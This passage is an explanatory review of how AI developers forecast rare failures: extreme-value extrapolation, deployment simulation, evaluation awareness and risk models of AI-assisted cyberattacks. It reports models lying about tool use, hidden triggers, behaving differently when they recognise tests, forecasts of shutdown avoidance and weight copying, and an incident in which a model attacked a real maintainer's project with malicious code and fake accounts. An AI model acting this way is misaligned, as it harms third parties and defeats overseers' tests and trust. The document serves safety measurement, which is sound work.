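For worst-prompt risk, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Because the typical error was a factor of 47, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

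The direction of the errors matters for safety because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-prompt risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal baseline in 72%.

Most of these tests measured a narrow proxy for harm. To save computation, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or one key word from that sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other wordings.

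A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real failures. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term, then forecast the worst of up to 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest probability of a key term rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

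The researchers also forecast three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and measured how likely it was to choose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no instructions in the test sample had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the average error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. Multiple-choice answers also may not match what a model does when it acts freely.

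None of these tests reached the scale of a popular AI service, which handles billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and the largest they tested was about a thousandfold. A tail that looks straight over the shorter range could still bend beyond it.

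### Predicting without a fitted line

When some of the tested prompts already exceed the threshold of interest, a developer can do without the line. Angell and colleagues estimate the share F(τ) of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, and calculate

P(worst of n new prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

If one tested prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 2,000 new prompts does is 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%. The researchers tested the formula on their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, using 30% to predict the rest, and the predictions were close at several thresholds. They split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts, which made prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

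The formula gives a risk of zero if no tested prompt exceeds the threshold. Forecasting prompts worse than any in the test requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line. The importance sampling estimates of Angell and colleagues could be better inputs for that line because they cover any answer the judge counts as harmful, rather than one fixed sentence.

Both approaches apply only to prompts from the same source as the test set. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often prompts make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and the estimates varied substantially with the method used to generate the prompts.

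### When forecasts are too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum found mathematically that the Gumbel-tail forecast is usually too high when the tail really is straight. One cause is that random scatter among the ten points makes the fitted line flatter than it should be, and a flatter line reaches a given rarity at a higher score.

With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, forecasts for a straight tail are too pessimistic on average. The average forecast equals the worst score expected from about 2.7 times the actual number of deployment prompts. A bias of this size would raise the forecast of 0.11 in the earlier example to 0.18. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias for straight tails, but a cautious developer might prefer to keep it.

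The results of Jones and colleagues fit this analysis. In a large deployment, the actual worst prompt exceeds the level Q(n) 63% of the time, so a perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low that often. Their forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

The shape of the tail can strengthen or cancel this bias. If high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, the forecast is too high, and if more slowly, it can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum examined four measures on real chatbot conversations, including toxicity and answer length. Tail shape differed greatly between measures and sample sizes, so no single correction would work for all four measures.

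The most dangerous error occurs when the test set misses a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual disguise that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. Extrapolating from a line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives a worst-prompt risk of 0.11, when the true figure is about 0.9. The developer would need to test about 60,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one disguised prompt.

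A developer can check the line by using 100 of the tested prompts to forecast the worst result among the other 900, and repeating this with different random splits. Large errors would be a reason to distrust the forecast to deployment scale, but small errors would be weaker evidence in its favour, because rare prompts missing from the test set are missing from every split.

### Training a model to fail predictably

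Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast works better. Their forecastability loss measures how badly the line predicts the worst prompts in a larger set:

loss = Σ_j w_j × (forecast score of the j-th worst prompt − its actual score)²

The weights w_j give equal importance to each tenfold range of deployment sizes. At every training step, the procedure randomly splits a pool of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, fits the line to the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error on the deployment set. Without a safeguard, training often made the model more predictable by making it less safe, because raising the actual risks can correct a forecast that is too high. The researchers therefore blocked any part of an adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk.

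In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, had to keep a one-token password secret. Most prompts were handwritten attempts to extract it, and a few were much stronger attacks that an optimisation program had produced. For passwords not seen in training, the new method reduced the squared error of the worst-prompt forecast about 60-fold, while training the model directly to leak less reduced it less than 20-fold. Both made leaks extremely unlikely, but the new method changed the model's ordinary answers far less.

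Part of such a gain can come from making all the failure probabilities lower and more alike, which makes them easier to forecast even if the tail is no straighter. Later experiments limited this effect and kept the model close to its original behaviour. The squared error still fell by a factor of 4.4 on a harder set of password prompts and by a factor of 3.2 on real user prompts marked as toxic.

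The second experiment used a program that learned to cross an 8-by-8 grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so a test set usually contained none of these layouts and a deployment set contained about three. The risk score was the expected shortfall from the best possible result. Forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as training directly for better performance (15-fold). After a simple recalibration of the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold for forecastability training and 26-fold for performance training.

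These experiments show that training can change the shape of a tail, but they don't solve the problem of unknown failures. The training pools contained examples of the rare attacks and the trap-filled layouts, and a developer cannot include examples of a kind of failure they have never found.

### Why a smooth tail cannot reveal a hidden trigger

A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until a particular cue appears, such as a secret phrase or a date. Suppose two models have the same failure probability on every prompt without the cue, but when the cue appears, one behaves safely and the other always fails. A test without the cue gives both models the same ten highest scores, so the line and the forecast are the same too, however precisely the developer measures each probability.

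If the cue appears in one prompt in 10 million, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of including it, but a billion uses would include it about 100 times. A clean test is therefore almost no evidence that the model lacks a trigger. The cue could also appear far more often in deployment, because an attacker who knows it can use it at will.

Extreme value theory does not remove this limit. In a large enough sample, the prompts with the cue would dominate the highest scores and change the shape of the tail, but a small sample contains no sign of the change. The forecast could give a warning only if prompts resembling the cue also raised the failure probability. Otherwise the developer needs other evidence, for example from searching for triggers, inspecting the training data or studying the model's internal workings.

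## Predicting failure rates in real use

The methods for extrapolating to deployment scale assume that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. In practice, users send other kinds of prompts, an agent's tools behave differently in a test than in real use, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. A confidence interval does not account for these differences.

Researchers call a change in the mix of prompts distribution shift. If w_k is the share of real prompts that are of kind k, and p_k is the model's failure rate on that kind, then

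failure rate in use = Σ_k w_k p_k

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary questions and on 1% of requests that involve tools. In a test where 10% of the prompts involve tools, its failure rate is 0.109%, and a million answers give a 95% interval of 0.103% to 0.115%. If half of all real requests involve tools, the failure rate in real use is 0.505%, more than four times the upper end of that interval.

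### The steps of a deployment simulation

A developer with a model already in use can take the mix of prompts from past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI on the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which reason before they answer. Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
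2. Have the new model write the next answer, using software that imitates the live service.
3. Search these answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the judge's instructions, then record the share of answers that the judge flags for each behaviour. These shares are the forecast, and they stay frozen.
5. After release, run the same judge on live conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

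The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful material. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts describe only part of live traffic.

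GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the live answers, so a forecast can match the live rate even if grading errors distort both figures.

Testing on real conversations still requires large samples. GPT-5.4's live rates for the 20 behaviours ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers. If the developer in the running example replaced the 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 real conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 35 per 100,000 would still have a 70% chance of not appearing in the sample.

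### How well the forecasts matched live traffic

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which covered nine kinds of disallowed content and used real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). The methods differed on only five changes, and three of those concerned extremist content, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from any model and so gave no prediction. When smaller changes are included,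 the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, and a median error of a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive when compared with a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, and the median errors are almost the same. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that preserves those differences gets a high correlation.

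In the formal test, the simulation predicted 11 of the 20 behaviours better than assuming unchanged rates did, but it was slightly worse on average. The test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the counts observed in real use, which gives most weight to common behaviours and large misses. The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

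| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For lying about tools, the method predicted a threefold rise that the assumption of no change missed. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the live rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecasts were also too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and underestimating a failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

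The simulation predicted rates more accurately than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. Selecting behaviours by how much their rates changed also guarantees that the assumption of no change does badly on them.

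### When the forecasts were frozen

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the live results. They later corrected a mistake in the estimates from the difficult prompts and a typo that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. The typo had made the assumption that rates would stay the same seem less accurate than it was.

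The table gives each version's p-value, calculated on the assumption that the simulation is no better than the alternative.

| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In April nobody had seen the live results, so the researchers could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. But only the March forecasts could have informed a decision to release GPT-5.4, and those were not significantly better than either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final comparison with difficult prompts does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

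There is less evidence on how well searches find new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers knew of only one new kind in this period, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A search of simulated GPT-5.1 answers would have found it before release, but this is a single success, identified in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 live conversations found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no new behaviour had a rate above about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

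OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures still require extrapolation or targeted tests.

### Splitting the error into two parts

A wrong forecast is more useful if the developer can tell why it was wrong. The simulated software may differ from the live service, or the conversations may have changed since the developer sampled them. After release, a third measurement separates the two. The developer runs the new model in the simulator again, this time on conversations that users have had with the new model itself. Let F be the original forecast, G the rate from this second simulation and A the live rate. Then

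A / F = (G / F) × (A / G)

F and G come from the same model and the same software, so G/F measures the effect of the changed conversations. G and A come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so A/G measures the effect of the imperfect software. For example, if F is 10 per 100,000, G is 15 and A is 60, the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the software for a factor of 4. If A had been 10 instead, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have been exactly right despite both.

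For GPT-5.4, the software caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The changed conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the software accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how the simulator and the live service sampled answers, which they say they have since fixed.

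The same case shows that a sampling interval can leave out most of a forecast's error. If the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about 200,000 simulated answers, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, it was based on about three flagged answers. The exact 95% interval for three in 200,000 is 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the live rate was eight times the upper end of that interval.

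A developer can't calculate G before release, because users haven't talked to the new model yet. But the developer can run the current model in the simulator on its own conversations and compare the result with its live rates. This would reveal many faults in the software in time to fix them, though faults that affect only a new behaviour could still go unnoticed.

The conversations also vary. Within a single model's life, the typical week-to-week variation in a behaviour's rate was larger than the typical difference between successive models. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. Sampling only the most recent conversations would probably reduce this part of the error, but the researchers sampled from a long period.

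### Simulating an agent's tools

Tools make accurate simulation much harder. An agent's run can include hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested the method on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. They gave the second model a record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it was made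 with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

Simulations of GPT-5.4's own coding runs produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. However, GPT-5.4 was also the model that failed to spot the simulations, and the simulator had been refined over eight rounds to fool it. A stronger model might be able to tell the simulations from real runs.

### Public conversations as a substitute

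Outside evaluators can't access users' private conversations with a developer's models, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish their conversations.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final answers to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a rough forecast is useful to outsiders, because they usually don't know the previous model's failure rates in real use and so can't use the strong alternative of assuming those rates won't change.

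*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The correlation between WildChat rates and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, which left little opportunity for such behaviour.

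Outsiders also rarely see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the deceptive and similar behaviours only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a judge can hardly detect that uncertainty without seeing the reasoning.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found any fault in their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models were also in a ranking based on Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates artificial test conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious misbehaviour, or that both rankings mostly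 reflect common, minor faults. Replacing GPT-5.4 with another OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the order, but two judges from the same company could share a bias towards its models.

### Evaluation awareness as a systematic error

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Let a be the share of test trials in which the model recognises the test, and b the share of real conversations that it mistakes for a test. If awareness is the only difference between the test and real use, then

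rate in use − test rate = (a − b) × (failure rate when unaware − failure rate when aware)

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it believes it is in real use and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate is 0.01% in tests and 0.95% in real use. Running more test trials would only make the estimate of the 0.01% rate more precise.

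Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of testing in three ways. They showed a fresh copy of the model each complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also counted how often the original model, in its reasoning, mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how often it considered how someone would grade or oversee it.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
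|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The simulated conversations resembled tests almost exactly as much as live ones did, which is the best evidence that deployment simulation avoids this error in ordinary chat. The other tests were easy to recognise as tests, often from their format, such as a request for a file with a standard name.

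A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task. In 8 of the 15 tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, although a fresh copy of the model labelled nearly all the transcripts from those 8 as tests. While working, the model either did not consider whether it was being tested or considered it without writing it down.

### The replay of an incident

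Awareness can also raise a failure rate if a model mistakes real people for part of a simulation. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

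If that belief caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in October by replaying the incident without internet access. They stopped the run just before the model submitted the malicious code and took the summary of earlier work it would use to continue. They then added clarifications, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They tried nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, and let the model continue 25 times with each, with another model simulating the tools' responses.

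When the researchers asked the model directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%, so the clarifications may have had a small effect, but not a large one. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a big difference, and even then the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

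This is good evidence that a mistaken belief about the maintainer does not fully explain the attack. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do on the real internet, because the replay was a simulation and the model may have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay for this reason.

The same study ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's later models did so far less often, with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none in 300 runs for Opus 5.5. But the later models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition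 of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, which may have made it more willing to attack.

### Whether the effect can be bounded

A bound is possible if the developer knows which trials the model recognised as tests. Leaving those trials out gives

failure rate when unaware ≤ test rate / (1 − a)

with equality if the model never fails when aware. If the model recognised 300 of the 1,000 clean trials, the other 700 give an upper bound of 0.43% instead of 0.30%. If it recognised 990, the remaining ten give a bound of 26%, and if it recognised them all, the test puts no limit on the failure rate when unaware.

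The weak point is a, the share of trials that the model recognised as tests. The model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on a, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When asked afterwards, Mythos 5 identified the simulated exercises as at least partly a test of its alignment 45% of the time, but it raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. Correcting for 2% would hardly change an upper bound, while correcting for 45% would nearly double it. The question itself may have suggested the idea to the model, which would inflate the 45% figure. The bound also assumes that recognised and unrecognised trials are otherwise alike, but the most artificial prompts are probably the easiest to recognise and the least like real use.

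A developer without a trustworthy upper limit on *a* can only test for the effect. They can add or remove a cue and see whether the failure rate changes, as in the replay. A change shows that the cue matters, but an unchanged rate rules out only a large effect of that cue. Comparing forecasts with live traffic covers every cue at once, but the result comes after release and doesn't separate the effect of awareness from other sources of error. It also covers only failures that are common enough to count and that the judge can detect.

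A model can also mistake real use for a simulation, which complicates both approaches. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found that a model's reasoning treated its surroundings as simulated in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal live traffic. A failure in a test that the model treated as simulated can therefore recur when the model mistakes real use for a simulation, and a developer who discarded such failures as artefacts would underestimate the failure rate in real use.

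Results that show no failures are harder to interpret. In another set of tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed the models' behaviour.

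## From failure rates to estimates of harm

To turn a failure rate into an estimate of harm, a developer needs to know how often the risky situation arises and how much damage a failure does. Yu and colleagues propose a simple formula:

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

Suppose a model gives 100 million answers a year, one in 10,000 concerns a risky subject, and the failure rate on that subject is 0.1%. The model then fails ten times a year, and if each failure costs $50,000 on average, the expected harm is $500,000. Yu and colleagues offer the formula for order-of-magnitude estimates, not precise predictions.

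Severity is the hardest of the three to estimate, because much has to happen between a harmful answer and any damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats test scores as inputs to a risk model. A risk model sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimates how likely and how damaging each scenario is.

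### A three-step example

Suppose a criminal group wants to use an AI model to attack a company. The group has to get past the model's safeguards, turn the model's help into working malware, and get the malware past the company's defences. An analyst's best estimate is that each step has a 10% chance of success if the earlier steps have succeeded. For each step, the analyst is 90% sure that the true chance is between 3.3% and 30%, a factor of three either way.

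The best estimates multiply to 0.1%. Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain that product is:

1. Draw a random value for each step from its range, for example 5%, 20% and 12%.
2. Multiply the values, which here gives 0.12%.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the results.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 90%.

The table assumes that the logarithm of each step's probability follows a bell curve.

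| How the three estimates are related | Median | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.1% | 0.015% to 0.67% | 0.2% |
| Errors always go the same way | 0.1% | 0.004% to 2.7% | 0.7% |

If the errors are independent, an overestimate of one step often offsets an underestimate of another, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 6.7 either way. If the analyst has misjudged AI capabilities in general, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction and the factor is 27. The mean also rises, because a few very high draws contribute a lot to it. With 1,000 attacks a year and damage of $1 million per success, the expected harm is about $2 million a year if the errors are independent and $7 million if they all go in the same direction.

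The steps can also depend on one another. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 55% of the time, while the rest succeed 5% of the time. Averaged across all attackers, the success rate at each step is 10%. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.1%, but the chance of completing all three steps is 1.7%, 17 times higher, because the attackers who pass one step are mostly the skilled ones. The chance of success rises from 10% at the first step to 33% at the second for those who passed the first, and to 52% at the third for those who passed both. An analyst who knew only the three averages could say only that the overall probability was between 0 and 10%.

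A Bayesian network represents such relationships as a diagram. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. In the example, a node for the attacker's skill would have arrows to all three steps. The simulation samples the attacker's skill first, then samples each step's outcome using the probability for that skill level.

Networks can also include alternative routes. If phishing has a 30% chance of success and exploiting a software flaw has an independent 20% chance, the probability that at least one works for an attacker who tries both is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. An attacker who can try only one, and picks phishing 60% of the time, succeeds 26% of the time.

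A refusal test provides evidence about the first step, but an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards can be higher than the test's failure rate because attackers can retry. If the failure rate is 0.3%, the upper bound from the clean test of 1,000 prompts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### From benchmark scores to attack steps

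*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a few publications as the foundation for modelling AI risks. One is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. The researchers define scenarios, break them into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose benchmarks as indicators of AI capability, estimate how the risk changes with benchmark scores, and combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

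Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each scenario,

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, criminal groups use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The researchers estimated that, without AI, ten groups would each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cost about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. They calculated the 6.4% by multiplying the probabilities of success at steps such as gaining access and moving through the network.

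To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts to suppose that a particular task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that system is to complete a given step of an attack. Repeating the question for tasks of increasing difficulty gives a table that converts a benchmark score into a probability.

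The conversion is rough. The best BountyBench result that the researchers used came from a system that solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. In their risk model, they treated this as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, yet the researchers used Cybench to estimate how AI affects the chance that a victim pays a ransom. They also assumed that attackers can get around any safeguards, so the results describe the risk from a system's capabilities before any reduction from refusals.

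### How much the estimated harm increased

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and the largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. The table shows the estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
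| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

These ranges describe uncertainty about the average annual harm, so the harm in a particular year could fall outside them. The most likely value in the first row is almost the same as the earlier estimate without AI, but they aren't directly comparable because the earlier one came from multiplying single estimates. The mean matters more for expected harm, and the long upper tail makes it much higher than the most likely value.

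Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the estimators expected AI tools to mislead or slow down these attackers. The estimators also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI, which lowers the mean by cutting off the upper tail. In the three-step example, removing all the uncertainty would halve the mean from 0.2% to 0.1% without changing any best estimate. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from overconfident estimates.

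No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The researchers also measured how much the distribution of total harm changes once one factor is known, and concluded that all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

The published ranges for the ransomware scenario suggest a less even split. With the AI systems of October 2025, the top of the 90% range is 34 times the bottom for the chance of success, 16 times for the number of attackers, 8 times for attempts and 7 times for recovery costs. Combining these as if they were independent gives a factor of 200, almost exactly the spread in the first row of the table. On a logarithmic scale, the chance of success accounts for about 45% of that spread. Better evidence about the attack steps would therefore reduce the uncertainty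 in this scenario the most.

The method probably underestimates extreme losses because it relies on experts' uncertainty about average damage, and people find it hard to account for very rare disasters in an average. If one successful attack in 10,000 cost $10 billion and the others cost $0.8 million each, the average would be about $1.8 million, but an expert who thought only of typical attacks would miss more than half of it.

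### How experts produce the numbers

The estimates came from a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lies in that range. An expert might answer 30%, with a range of 10% to 60% and 80% confidence. The analyst then fits a Beta distribution to these answers.

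In each run of the simulation, Murray and colleagues take all the values from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves the tendency of an expert who is optimistic about one step to be optimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 10% probability and another gives each 30%. Sampling one expert per run gives an average probability of 1.4% that all three steps occur, while choosing an expert separately for each step gives 0.8%.

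Checking the calibration of the experts' ranges requires questions with known answers, but the true values of most quantities in these risk models are unknown. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues instead checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. This test can't detect an error that the whole group shares.

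The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false figures. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but three out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%.

Recruiting experts is a bottleneck. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds for the ransomware scenario alone. The researchers therefore also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make estimates for all nine scenarios, with prompts describing five kinds of cybersecurity expert. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) argues that using language models as experts could make structured estimates cheap enough for wide use, and that people can inspect and challenge the models' reasoning.

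In the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times as large. The language model also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which contradicts the instruction that such a system could solve the easier ones too.

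The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model and probably shared its errors. Only the language model covered the other eight scenarios, so the harm estimates for those may be too low.

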